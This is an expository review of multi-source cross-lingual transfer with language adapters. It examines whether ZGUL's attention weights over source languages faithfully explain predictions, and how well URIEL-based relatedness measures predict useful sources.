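# Attention over source languages and linguistic relatedness: is the attention a faithful explanation?

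## Transfer from several source languages and what a faithful explanation is

In multi-source transfer, engineers train a model on a task in several source languages that have labelled examples, then apply it to a target language that has few or none. Rathore, Dhingra and colleagues (2023), in *ZGUL*, did this for named-entity recognition in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Named-entity recognition means marking the words in a sentence that name a person, a place or an organisation. They trained a tagger on about 55,000 sentences of English, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with no Assamese, and tested it on 100 Assamese sentences.

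The tagger contains a small module for each of four source languages. When it tags an Assamese sentence, it gives each module a source weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Bengali gets the largest weight, as a linguist would expect. Rathore and colleagues used URIEL, a database of language features, to score each language's relatedness to Assamese, and Bengali scored 0.56, Hindi 0.35, Urdu 0.29 and English 0.14.

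The weights may mean that the tagger relies mainly on what it learned from Bengali when it tags Assamese. But they could also match what a linguist would expect while the predictions come from elsewhere, such as the large part of the model that all four languages share.

### Pretrained models and language adapters

That shared part is multilingual BERT (mBERT), a pretrained model. Its developers trained one neural network on raw text in about a hundred languages by hiding some of the words and adjusting the network until it predicted them well. The network cuts text into word pieces, represents each piece as a vector (a list of numbers), and revises the vectors layer by layer. To use such a model for a task, engineers usually continue its training on labelled examples in one source language and then run it directly on the target language. *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages*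 (2025) reports that most existing approaches use this single-source method, typically with English.

The recipe works worst where people need it most. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, blame limited capacity: one network of fixed size cannot represent the world's 7,000-odd languages, and it does especially badly on those missing from its training text. Their remedy is the language adapter, a small module that they insert in every layer of the pretrained model while leaving the model itself frozen. For one word piece in one layer the adapter computes

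adapter(h, r) = U · ReLU(D · h) + r

Here r is the output of the frozen layer, and h, the adapter's input, is r after a rescaling step. The down-projection matrix D compresses h, say from 768 numbers to 48. ReLU, a nonlinearity, then replaces every negative number with zero, and the up-projection matrix U restores the original length. Without ReLU, D and U would be equivalent to a single matrix. Finally, the residual connection adds r, so the adapter only supplies a correction to the pretrained layer's output.

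Engineers first train an adapter for each language on unlabelled text, using the same exercise of guessing hidden words. Then they stack a second module, the task adapter, on top of the source language's adapter and train only the task adapter, on labelled data. To move from English to Quechua, they replace the English adapter with the Quechua one and keep the task adapter.

### Why combine several adapters

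The swap needs a Quechua adapter, and for most languages nobody has made one. When Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties*, looked at AdapterHub, the public store of such modules, it covered about 50 languages. The natural fallback is to borrow the adapter of a close relative. They tried this for named-entity recognition in nine languages, including Marathi, Faroese and Ukrainian, and it did slightly worse than keeping the English adapter in place. The English adapter scored 61.0 and the best related adapter 59.7. (The scale is F1, which runs to 100 and combines how many of the names a tagger finds with how many of its marks are right.) 

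Averaging the outputs of several adapters with equal weights scored 63.9, better than either. Wang and colleagues then used entropy minimisation to set the weights separately for each sentence. Starting from equal weights, their method measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Ten steps raised the average score to 66.5.

They also found that the English adapter received the most weight in both groups of languages they plotted, one around Icelandic and one around Hindi, although each group contained a closer relative of the target language. They attribute the strength of the English adapter to the task adapter, which had been trained on top of it and worked best with it. When they trained task adapters on top of other languages instead, adding English helped less. In this case, the weights reflected how useful each adapter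 was, which had little to do with how closely the languages were related.

Researchers still combine adapters. *Sequential Adapter Stacking for Cross-Lingual Low-Resource ASR* (2026) describes speech recognition methods that mix several language adapters using learned weights. In *Typologically Informed Parameter Aggregation*, Accou and Poelman (2026) instead compute each weight directly from the recorded similarity between source and target. They merge the adapters' parameters in those proportions and use the result in place of the missing adapter. Over 234 languages and five tasks, this averaged 54.1, against 45.0 for a model fine-tuned on English alone and 43.1 for merging with equal weights. A correlation between weights and relatedness would be a finding only if the weights were learned, because Accou and Poelman's method builds it in.

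The results come mostly from models like mBERT. Accou and Poelman saw no strong results in early trials with the newer Gemma and Qwen models. Schlenker, Kunz and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for 13 languages in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and their paper's title, *Only for the Unseen Languages, Say the Llamas*, indicates that the adapters are useful only for unseen languages.

### Attention, over words and over modules

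The usual way to learn such weights is attention, the operation around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design that mBERT shares. It works with three kinds of vector. A query represents the position that is gathering information. Every candidate source of information has a key, which determines how well it matches the query, and a value, which is what it contributes. The layer multiplies the query with each key component by component and adds up the products, which gives one score per candidate. It divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, converts them to weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

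Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division is housekeeping. Longer vectors produce more widely scattered scores, and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that for independent, standardised components dividing by √d brings the variance back to one. Softmax itself, for scores s₁ to sₙ, is

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

so that every weight is positive and all of them together make 1.

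Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, applied nearly the same arithmetic to modules instead of words. They trained one adapter for each of 16 tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. They then froze the adapters and the pretrained model, and trained only the query, key and value matrices. In each layer, the query for each word piece comes from the output of the layer's feed-forward part, and each adapter's key and value come from that adapter's output. Softmax runs over the adapters, without dividing the scores by √d first.

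A small example with invented numbers illustrates the attention's output. It has three language adapters, the query is (1, 2), and each value is a single number.

| Adapter | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Hindi | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| English | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

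Bengali has two thirds of the weight, but English contributes most to the sum because its value is much larger. Real values are long vectors and rarely differ this much in size, but a weight still only scales a contribution, so it doesn't measure how large the contribution is. Each weight also depends on which other adapters are included. Adding an Urdu adapter with a score of 1 lowers Bengali's weight from 0.67 to 0.53, though nothing about Bengali has changed. And if every adapter's output includes the same residual r, as in the adapter formula above, the average contains r unchanged whatever the weights are, so the weights affect only the corrections.

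Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues explicitly assumed that an adapter gets a high weight when its information is useful for the task. On that assumption, they found that many tasks drew on the adapter for MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and they noted that this agreed with earlier work on MNLI as a training aid. The agreement is reassuring, but it checks the weights against what researchers already expected, as comparing weights with relatedness does for languages. Rathore and colleagues extended AdapterFusion from tasks to languages and added a second set of source weights, computed from the recorded features of each language.

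Most of the debate about attention as explanation concerns word-level attention, which weights the words of the input rather than the source languages. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, study classifiers that use word-level attention. Given a film review, for example, such a network assigns each word a weight, computes the weighted sum of the words' vectors, and uses that sum to classify the review as favourable or not. People who read the weights as an explanation assume that the heavily weighted words determined the classification. Other researchers have tested this assumption by altering the weights, with disputed results.

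Those results do not transfer automatically to source weights. An experimenter can delete a word from a review and see whether the prediction changes, but an Assamese sentence has no Bengali part to delete, so the experimenter has to remove or reweight a module instead. Anyone can also read a review and judge which words matter, but nobody can tell from an Assamese sentence how much Hindi should count, so relatedness scores are used as the standard of comparison.

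Tutek and Šnajder point out that the vector for a word already carries information from the rest of the sentence, so its attention weight does not reflect that word alone. Attention weights over source languages have a similar problem, since a vector that reaches the Bengali adapter in a late layer has already passed through mixtures of all the adapters in earlier layers.

### Faithful and plausible

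Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its prediction. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, after training on justifications written by people. Its justifications will sound right because it was trained to imitate human ones, but they are not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the decision.

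The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and assumes it describes how the model actually reached the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

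Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply directly to source weights. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because human judgement measures plausibility, and that a design that looks transparent, such as attention, must still pass the same tests as any other explanation. The first guideline is easy to break. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision, but then make this concrete by asking whether the weight falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant. By that standard, a classifier that actually relied on an irrelevant word would count as unfaithful for putting its weight there.

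A correlation with something desirable also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented cases, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with these highlights because they track correctness, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers.

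Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, because every explanation simplifies and one can always find an input on which it fails. Researchers still use their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the two as separate dimensions, adds a third for whether an explanation helps its user, and tests whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. Researchers have no agreed measure that they could simply apply to the Assamese tagger.

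### The question about relatedness

Researchers have analyzed such models with the Pearson correlation, r, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, with 0 meaning no such relation. To compute r, one multiplies each pair's deviations from their averages, averages these products, and divides the result by the product of the two standard deviations.

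Because of that division, r ignores how large the differences between the weights are. Suppose the tagger gave Bengali 0.26, Hindi and Urdu 0.25 each, and English 0.24. The correlation with the relatedness scores for Assamese would be about 0.99, although the tagger would barely distinguish between its sources. Weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 would favor Bengali far more strongly but give a lower r, about 0.92.

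Relatedness scores come from grammatical descriptions and family trees, not from the model, so agreement with them mainly shows that the source weights are plausible, meaning that they look as a linguist would expect. An argument for faithfulness must also show that related languages are the useful ones for the task and that the tagger's predictions depend on the weights it gives them. For example, Assamese shares its script with Bengali, so Bengali might get its weight because of the script rather than grammar or ancestry. And the correlation between weights and relatedness could be just as high even if shuffling the weights would not change the predictions.

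## How linguistic relatedness is measured, and whether it predicts useful sources

Rathore and colleagues took their relatedness scores from URIEL. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, reviewed 198 works that cite URIEL or lang2vec, the tool for querying it, and found that many used URIEL's scores to measure how similar two languages are. Comparing source weights with these scores assumes that the scores are accurate and that related languages are more useful sources, and both assumptions hold only in part.

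### From descriptions of grammar to distances

URIEL pools databases that linguists compiled for other purposes. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), Syntactic Structures of the World's Languages (SSWL) and Ethnologue record facts about grammar, such as whether the object follows the verb. WALS and Ethnologue also cover phonology (how a language organises its sounds). PHOIBLE lists each language's consonants and vowels. Glottolog places languages in family trees and gives their locations.

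Each grammatical fact becomes a yes-or-no feature, with a 1 if the language has the property, a 0 if it lacks it and a blank if nobody recorded it. Each language has three lists of these values, called feature vectors, for syntax, phonology and sound inventory. Where the databases conflict, URIEL offers several ways to merge them. The union vector has a 1 wherever at least one database has a 1, while the average vector can contain fractions. Another version fills the blanks with guesses from similar languages, using a procedure that URIEL's developers never fully described.

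The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

S(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For vectors of zeros and ones, the numerator is the number of features that both languages have, and the denominator is the square root of the product of the number of features in each language. If one language has 16 features, another has 25 and they share 12, then S = 12/√(16 × 25) = 0.6. Features that both languages lack do not affect S.

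The documentation is inconsistent about how S becomes a distance. According to lang2vec's, the distance is simply 1 − S, here 0.40. URIEL's describes the angle between the two vectors. Because no entry is negative, the angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives

distance = (2/π) · arccos(S)

which is 0.59 in the example. Toossi and colleagues tried to recompute the published distances for every pair of languages. The rescaled angle, applied to union vectors, reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places, against 24% for 1 − S. They could not explain the rest. Both formulas put pairs of languages in the same order but space them differently, so the choice between them changes a Pearson correlation.

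Genetic distance comes from Glottolog's family trees. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) use a simple version, the proportion of branching points shared by the paths from the root of the family to each of the two languages. They warn that this is only a rough guide, because large or well-studied families have more levels in their trees.

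### Missing values

Linguists have described some languages in great detail and others hardly at all. URIEL supplies distances for 4,005 languages, but 1,735 of them (43%) have empty syntax vectors. Phonology vectors are empty for 73% of the languages, and 31% have no syntax, phonology or inventory features. Many of the others have only a few features. Among languages with any syntactic data, the most common range is 11 to 15 syntactic features.

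URIEL nevertheless gives a distance for every pair of languages. Toossi and colleagues tested different rules for filling the blanks against the published distances. They concluded that URIEL probably replaces a completely empty vector with a vector of ones, and each blank in a partly filled vector with a 0.

Replacing an empty vector with ones has an odd consequence. Take an undocumented language u, whose vector now consists of n ones, and a documented language v with k ones. They have k ones in common, and the lengths of the vectors are √n and √k, so

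S = k / (√n · √k) = √(k/n)

This expression depends only on k, the number of features recorded as present in v, and not on how the two grammars compare. If there are 100 features, a language with 50 recorded as present is at a distance of 0.50 from every undocumented language, and a language with 10 is at a distance of 0.80. Every undocumented target therefore gets the same ranking of sources, with the source that has the most features recorded as present first. Two undocumented languages are at a distance of 0 from each other, as if they were the same language.

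*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) lists distances between some languages of Central and South America. URIEL puts Cuna and Boruca at 0.00 from each other and both at exactly 0.80 from Quiche, which suggests that the vectors for Cuna and Boruca may be empty. By contrast, a measure that linguists designed for such comparisons puts Cuna as far from Boruca as from Quiche.

Treating blanks as zeros also distorts the distances of partly documented languages. If two languages have identical grammars, with 40 features present, but linguists have recorded only 10 of the 40 for one of them, then S = 10/√(40 × 10) = 0.5, and the distance is 0.67 instead of 0. Khan and colleagues point out that URIEL gives Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other easily, a syntactic distance of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for English and French. They suspect poor data is the cause.

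These errors mainly affect languages with few resources, which are the languages engineers need multi-source transfer for. A study with well-documented sources can still go wrong if the target is poorly documented, because every relatedness score involves the target.

### Attempts at repair

Khan and colleagues built URIEL+ to deal with these problems. It draws on five additional or updated databases. The most important for syntax is Grambank, which has grammatical data on about 2,500 languages. URIEL+ has some syntactic data for 3,730 languages, up from 2,269. If no feature is recorded for both languages in a pair, URIEL+ gives no distance, whereas URIEL gave a meaningless one. Croatian and Serbian now have a syntactic distance of 0.00, and their phonological distance is left undefined.

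Even so, 87% of the values in the enlarged table are blank. The software can fill them in, and Khan and colleagues tested several methods for doing this by hiding a fifth of the known values and trying to recover them. The best method got 89% right, a modest improvement on the 80% from a simple baseline that uses each feature's average. The test may be easier than filling in real blanks, because the hidden values usually belong to languages about which much else is known. URIEL+ also offers a confidence score for each pair of languages, based on how complete their records are, how well the databases agree and how reliable the filled-in values are.

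It is unclear whether the new URIEL+ distances agree with linguists better than URIEL's do. For 20 pairs of Central and South American languages, the rank correlation with the linguists' measure was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+. With so few pairs, a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

Some researchers compare languages only on features with recorded values. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) compared Spanish with 11 other languages on the 49 syntactic features for which WALS has values for all of them. Spanish differed from Italian on none of these features, from English on 4, and from Japanese on 23. Blaschke and colleagues compare each pair on the features recorded for both languages, and discard the pair if these make up less than half of the total. They avoided lang2vec's published distances after noticing that the tool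 wrongly returned the maximum distance for some languages regardless of the other language. Their distances are more trustworthy but exist for fewer languages.

### Other yardsticks

Besides distances based on syntax and ancestry, lang2vec provides geographic distance over the earth's surface and distances between sound systems and sound inventories. Blaschke and colleagues add lexical similarity, taken from comparative word lists, and the overlap in characters and words between the datasets themselves.

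These measures need not all agree. A family tree records common descent, but grammars keep changing after two languages split, and neighbouring languages borrow words and constructions whatever their ancestry. Scripts often spread with religions and governments. In the data of Blaschke and colleagues, lexical and genetic similarity correlate strongly (r = 0.87), but genetic similarity correlates less with grammatical similarity as measured by Grambank (r = 0.56). Very close relatives always have similar syntax, but unrelated languages can too. Even the two grammar databases, Grambank and lang2vec's syntactic features, correlate at only 0.61, so a study's result can depend on which one it uses.

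URIEL and URIEL+ contain no information about script. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and basic vocabulary, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. In *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Dolicki and Spanakis (2021) trained XLM-R, a multilingual model similar to mBERT, on one source language at a time and tested it on all the others. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), Urdu was by far the best source for Hindi, with 94% accuracy compared with 79% for the runner-up, Turkish. Hindi was just as clearly the best source for Urdu.

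For named-entity recognition, neither Hindi nor Urdu was among the other's three best sources. Urdu did best with Arabic and Persian, which share its script, and Hindi did best with Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari. Script can't be the whole explanation, since Hindi's second-best source was Georgian. A syntactic or genetic score would have paired Hindi and Urdu for both tasks, which would have been a poor choice for named-entity recognition. Tamil was a better source than Hindi for Bengali (the top-weighted source for Assamese in the tagger of Rathore and colleagues), even though Tamil is from an unrelated family.

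### Comparing targets and comparing sources

Before much evidence existed, engineers usually chose a source language by intuition, often one from the same family. In *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such rules of thumb against thousands of trained models. They scored each rule by how well it predicted the three best sources for a target, on a scale where 100 means a perfect ranking. Genetic distance scored 51 for entity linking (matching names to encyclopedia entries) but 15 for part-of-speech tagging, and syntactic distance scored 46 and 4 on the same tasks. They then trained a program, LangRank, to combine the distances with facts about the datasets, such as word overlap. It scored 63 and 29, better than any single measure, but it was still far from reliable for tagging.

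Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, studied pretrained models with English as the only source language. Syntactic similarity to English correlated highly with accuracy in tagging and in dependency parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which. In natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy correlated closely with the amount of target-language text in the pretraining data. On this task, mBERT lost 14 points when it moved from English to Chinese and 21 when it moved to Hindi, although Hindi, like English, is Indo-European.

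A study with a single source language can only compare targets, for example by showing that a model trained on English does worse on Thai than on French. Source weights compare several sources for the same target, and a relatedness measure may be good at one of these comparisons and poor at the other.

Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), in *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, have results that illustrate the difference. They trained mBERT for natural language inference on each of 15 languages and tested every version on all 15. With English as the only source, the correlation between accuracy and syntactic distance was −0.74. (It is negative because accuracy falls as distance grows.) Over all pairs of different languages it was −0.32. Dolicki and Spanakis also pooled all pairs, for three tasks:

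| Task and model | Syntactic distance | Geographic distance | Genetic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, XLM-R, all sources | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Named-entity recognition, XLM-R, all sources | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Natural language inference, XLM-R, all sources | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Natural language inference, mBERT, all sources | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Natural language inference, mBERT, English only | −0.74 | −0.51 | −0.61 |

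Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. A correlation of −0.32 therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation of −0.18 for named-entity recognition accounts for about 3%. The largest correlation for tagging, −0.38, accounts for only 14%, although Dolicki and Spanakis describe the tagging correlations as strong.

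Pooling targets is also a problem, because some are hard for every source. In Philippy and colleagues' results, accuracy on Swahili is between 45% and 52% for all 14 other sources. The pooled correlation mixes such differences between targets with differences between sources, so it doesn't cleanly measure how well distance ranks the sources for one target.

Sources also differ in general quality. Hindi was the best source for Urdu, at 63.3%, slightly better than training on Urdu itself. For Hindi, the best source was German, and Urdu ranked tenth of 14. Averaged over all targets, German was the strongest source and Urdu the weakest. Hindi and Urdu are each other's closest relatives among the 15 languages, so choosing sources by ancestry would have given the best source for Urdu but not for Hindi.

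Dolicki and Spanakis thought part of the problem was that the aggregate distance weights every grammatical feature equally. They fitted simple models that predicted transfer accuracy from either syntactic distance or the two languages' separate WALS features. With separate features, the typical error fell from 10 percentage points to 4 for tagging and from 12 to 5 for named-entity recognition. I would be wary, though, of treating this as an improvement in choosing sources.

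A model given the target's features can learn that certain targets are hard for every source, but this doesn't help with choosing a source for a particular target. One of the most informative features for named-entity recognition was whether numerals follow nouns in the target language, as they do in Burmese, Swahili, Thai and Yoruba.

They also concluded that no source is best for every task. For Bulgarian, the best source was French in tagging, Russian in named-entity recognition and Thai in natural language inference. The runner-up was less than one point behind each time.

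### Ranking the sources for one target

Blaschke and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 263 languages and a design that suits the question about source weights. For each target, they correlated the sources' similarity to the target with the accuracy those sources produced, then averaged the correlations over targets. This removes differences in difficulty between targets. They counted correlations that could be due to chance as zero, which pulls the averages towards zero.

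In dependency parsing, syntactic similarity had an average correlation of 0.57 with accuracy, the highest of all the measures. It also had the highest correlation in part-of-speech tagging, but only 0.37, close to word overlap at 0.33. The same trained models performed both tasks on the same text, so the difference comes from the task.

For topic classification, in which a model sorts sentences into seven topics, the result depended on the classifier's input. A version that used only short strings of characters did best with sources that shared many three-character strings with the target (0.65). When the researchers converted all the text to the Latin alphabet, lexical similarity became the best predictor (0.61). When they gave the classifier mBERT's vectors, no measure exceeded 0.27, and accuracy depended instead on which languages were in mBERT's pretraining text. It averaged 68% if that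 text included both the source and the target, 47% if it included only the target and 33% if it included neither.

Pretraining made a difference to parsing and tagging too. For targets in mBERT's pretraining text, the correlations with syntactic similarity rose to 0.69 for parsing and 0.46 for tagging. The correlations for the remaining targets must therefore be below the overall averages, and these targets are the kind of language for which several sources are most needed.

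If a model's weights exactly matched the usefulness of each source, they would correlate with syntactic similarity only as strongly as usefulness does, which in these figures is about 0.57 on average in parsing and 0.37 in tagging. Weights can therefore be good without closely following linguistic similarity. Blaschke and colleagues did not test named-entity recognition, and the closest equivalents for that task are the weak pooled correlations from Dolicki and Spanakis.

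Relatedness is more useful for finding a reasonable source than the correlations suggest. In parsing, the syntactically most similar source scored on average 7 points below the best available one, and the closest relative scored 8 points below. The source with the most training data scored 21 points below. Trying the three most similar sources and keeping the best reduced the gap to 3 points, and choosing a source by its results on a similar task, tagging, reduced it to 1 point.

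The finding about parsing contradicts Lin and colleagues, who found syntactic distance a poor guide to parsing and word overlap a much better one. Blaschke and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in the languages and experimental set-ups. URIEL's missing values could also have contributed, since the earlier study used its published distances. But when Khan and colleagues reran LangRank with distances from URIEL+, its scores rose by 3 points or less, and only the gain in machine translation was statistically significant. Better distances alone therefore probably don't explain the different findings.

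### Grammar or something that comes with it

Languages with similar grammar often share words too, so a correlation with syntactic similarity does not prove that syntax is responsible. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky controlled for shared words by giving each language a separate vocabulary, so "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish counted as different words. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network than the transformer, to predict text in one language. Then they froze everything except the word vectors, retrained those on Spanish and measured how well the network predicted Spanish text.

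Similar syntax still helped. The number of syntactic disagreements with Spanish accounted for 78% of the variation in the results, and for 83% among Indo-European languages. Romanian is much more closely related to Spanish than English is, but the two disagree with Spanish on almost the same number of features (5 and 4 respectively) and did equally well as starting points. This suggests grammar mattered more than ancestry. Beyond a certain distance, further differences in syntax had little effect on the results. The experiment covers only 12 languages and one target, and its networks had no multilingual pretraining, so it shows that syntax can matter by itself but not how much it matters in a model like mBERT.

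### Several sources at once

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained on one source at a time. A source that is excellent alone may add little to a combination if another source already supplies the same information. For example, Urdu might add little to a tagger that has already learned from Hindi.

Ngo and Nguyen (2024), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multiple Source and Target Languages*, tested combinations in information extraction, the task of pulling structured facts out of text. They used one dataset for finding words that describe events, in 8 languages, and another for finding pairs of entities and the relation between them, in 14 languages. They began with single sources and 14 distances, most of them computed from URIEL's features. Several distances had correlations above 0.7 with transfer scores on one dataset, but none did well on both. Syntax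 and sound inventory predicted transfer for relations, while only phonology did for events. There is no obvious reason why a language's sound system should matter to a model that reads text, and with only 8 languages, phonology may coincide with some other factor.

They then defined a combined distance, weighted 40% syntax, 20% phonology and 40% sound inventory. Its correlation with transfer was above 0.6 in every setting, but they chose the weights after looking at results on the same two datasets, so the correlation is probably lower on new tasks.

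Their test with several sources is more informative. They sorted the languages into groups by combined distance and trained models on two or three source languages together. Choosing sources using these groups beat a random choice by an average of 3.0 F1 points for events and 3.7 for relations, with gains ranging from 1.4 to 8.2 points depending on the targets. However, a random choice is easy to beat, and the datasets varied greatly in size. Italian made up a fifth of the training data for relations, and Ukrainian less than half a percent.

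Accou and Poelman's results with merged adapters are more direct evidence about source weights. Weights computed from recorded similarity did much better than equal weights, so relatedness can evidently be a good basis for setting them, even though it often fails to identify the single best source.

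## The ZGUL experiment: correlating attention over languages with relatedness

Accou and Poelman fixed their weights in advance from recorded similarity. ZGUL, the tagger that Rathore and colleagues built, learns its weights from labelled sentences, so they could test whether it had learned to favour related languages. They considered the weights interpretable if sources closer to the target in ancestry and syntax got higher weights. A high correlation is enough to meet that definition, but faithfulness also depends on how the weights affect the predictions. Even as evidence that the weights reflect relatedness, the correlations are weaker than their size suggests.

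### Two networks and two sets of weights

In every layer of mBERT, ZGUL has two attention networks that weight the same frozen language adapters. One of them, FUSION, is AdapterFusion with languages in place of tasks, so its query q comes from the word piece and its keys K from the adapters' outputs:

FUSION weights = softmax((W_q q)ᵀ (W_k K))

Each layer has its own trained matrices W_q and W_k. The attention weights change from one word piece to the next because q does. For a Hindi loanword in an Assamese sentence, the model could rely mainly on the Hindi adapter, while relying on the Bengali adapter for the surrounding words.

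The other network, LANG2VEC, which shares its name with the tool for querying URIEL, makes no use of the words. Its query describes the language of the sentence. A small trained network converts 103 yes-or-no syntactic features from URIEL into a vector l, and does the same for each source language to give the keys L:

LANG2VEC weights = softmax(lᵀ W_L L)

In a given layer, every word piece of every Assamese sentence therefore starts with the same LANG2VEC weights.

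Each network adds up the adapters' values in proportion to its weights. ZGUL joins the two sums end to end and passes them through a linear layer to the task adapter. Let A and B be the parts of the linear layer's matrix that act on the FUSION sum and the LANG2VEC sum, let f₁ and g₁ be the FUSION and LANG2VEC weights of the first source, and let v₁ be the value from its adapter. Apart from a constant, the task adapter then receives

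(f₁A + g₁B)v₁ + (f₂A + g₂B)v₂ + …

with one term for each source. How much the Bengali adapter contributes depends on both of its weights and on A and B. If training had shrunk B almost to nothing, LANG2VEC could give Bengali 0.9 or 0.1 and the output would barely change. Rathore and colleagues do not report the sizes of A and B. Taking out either network lowers ZGUL's average accuracy, which suggests that both parts do some work, but the correlation test treats each set of weights as if it acted alone.

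For the Slavic languages, ZGUL trains on about 179,000 sentences, but they come from only three languages, so the network is trained on only three different LANG2VEC queries. To tag a sentence in Pomak, a Slavic language of the southern Balkans, it must extrapolate from those three queries to a fourth. The new language probably gets weights like those of whichever training language has the most similar features, but this is a guess, since Rathore and colleagues give weights only for the target languages.

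At test time ZGUL adjusts both sets of weights with 1, 5 or 10 steps of entropy minimisation, the method of Wang and colleagues, but starts from the learned weights instead of equal ones. Wang and colleagues used one set of weights for all the words in a layer, whereas ZGUL adjusts the weights of each word piece separately, so even the LANG2VEC weights can differ from word to word afterwards.

Rathore and colleagues chose the number and size of the steps for each target by testing on labelled sentences from the most closely related source. They identified that source with the same relatedness scores that they later compared with the weights, so the scores are not completely independent of the model, though the effect on the weights is probably small.

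### The languages and the test

The experiment covers 15 target languages in four groups, with a separate tagger for each group. English is a source in all four.

| Group | Other sources | Targets | Task | Source-target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | German, Icelandic | Faroese, Gothic, Swiss German | Part-of-speech tagging | 9 |
| Slavic | Russian, Czech | Pomak, Upper Sorbian, Old East Slavic, Old Church Slavonic | Part-of-speech tagging | 12 |
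| African | Amharic, Swahili, Wolof | Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin | Named-entity recognition | 24 |
| Indo-Aryan | Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | Assamese, Bhojpuri | Named-entity recognition | 8 |

mBERT was not pretrained on any of the target languages, although it had seen their scripts. Rathore and colleagues justify the grouping by genetic similarity. Hausa, for example, is in the African group because its closest relative among the sources is Amharic. Luo has a genetic similarity of zero to every source, so they placed it by its syntax, which is most like Wolof's.

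For each target, they averaged the final weights over all word pieces, layers and test sentences. This leaves one FUSION weight and one LANG2VEC weight for each source-target pair. Averaging discards a lot of information. For example, a source with a weight of 0.9 in the first half of the layers and 0.1 in the second half has the same average as a source with 0.5 throughout, although the two affect the computation at different stages.

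The relatedness of two languages is the mean of their syntactic and genetic similarity, both from lang2vec. Bengali and Assamese have a genetic similarity of 0.75 and a syntactic similarity of 0.38, which gives 0.565 (0.56 in the published table). Rathore and colleagues computed Pearson correlations between attention weights and relatedness for each language group. They did the same for a baseline whose weights come from entropy minimisation alone. The baseline's task adapter is trained on the same source languages, using the language adapter that matches each sentence. At test time, the baseline starts with equal weights for all source languages.

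| Weights | Germanic | Slavic | African | Indo-Aryan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANG2VEC | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| FUSION | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Entropy minimisation only | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Rathore and colleagues consider the correlations for ZGUL high, especially in the Slavic and Indo-Aryan groups. They conclude that the model gives more attention to linguistically related languages, and that relatedness is a reasonable proxy for how much weight each source language should get. They explain LANG2VEC's higher values by its direct access to language features, which FUSION can only learn from the words.

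They take the baseline's low correlations to mean that entropy minimisation alone does not capture relatedness, and suggest this as a possible reason for its lower accuracy. In the Slavic group, however, the baseline's accuracy was only one point below ZGUL's, even though its correlation was 0.14 and ZGUL's was 0.93. Ignoring relatedness therefore cannot have reduced the baseline's accuracy much in that group.

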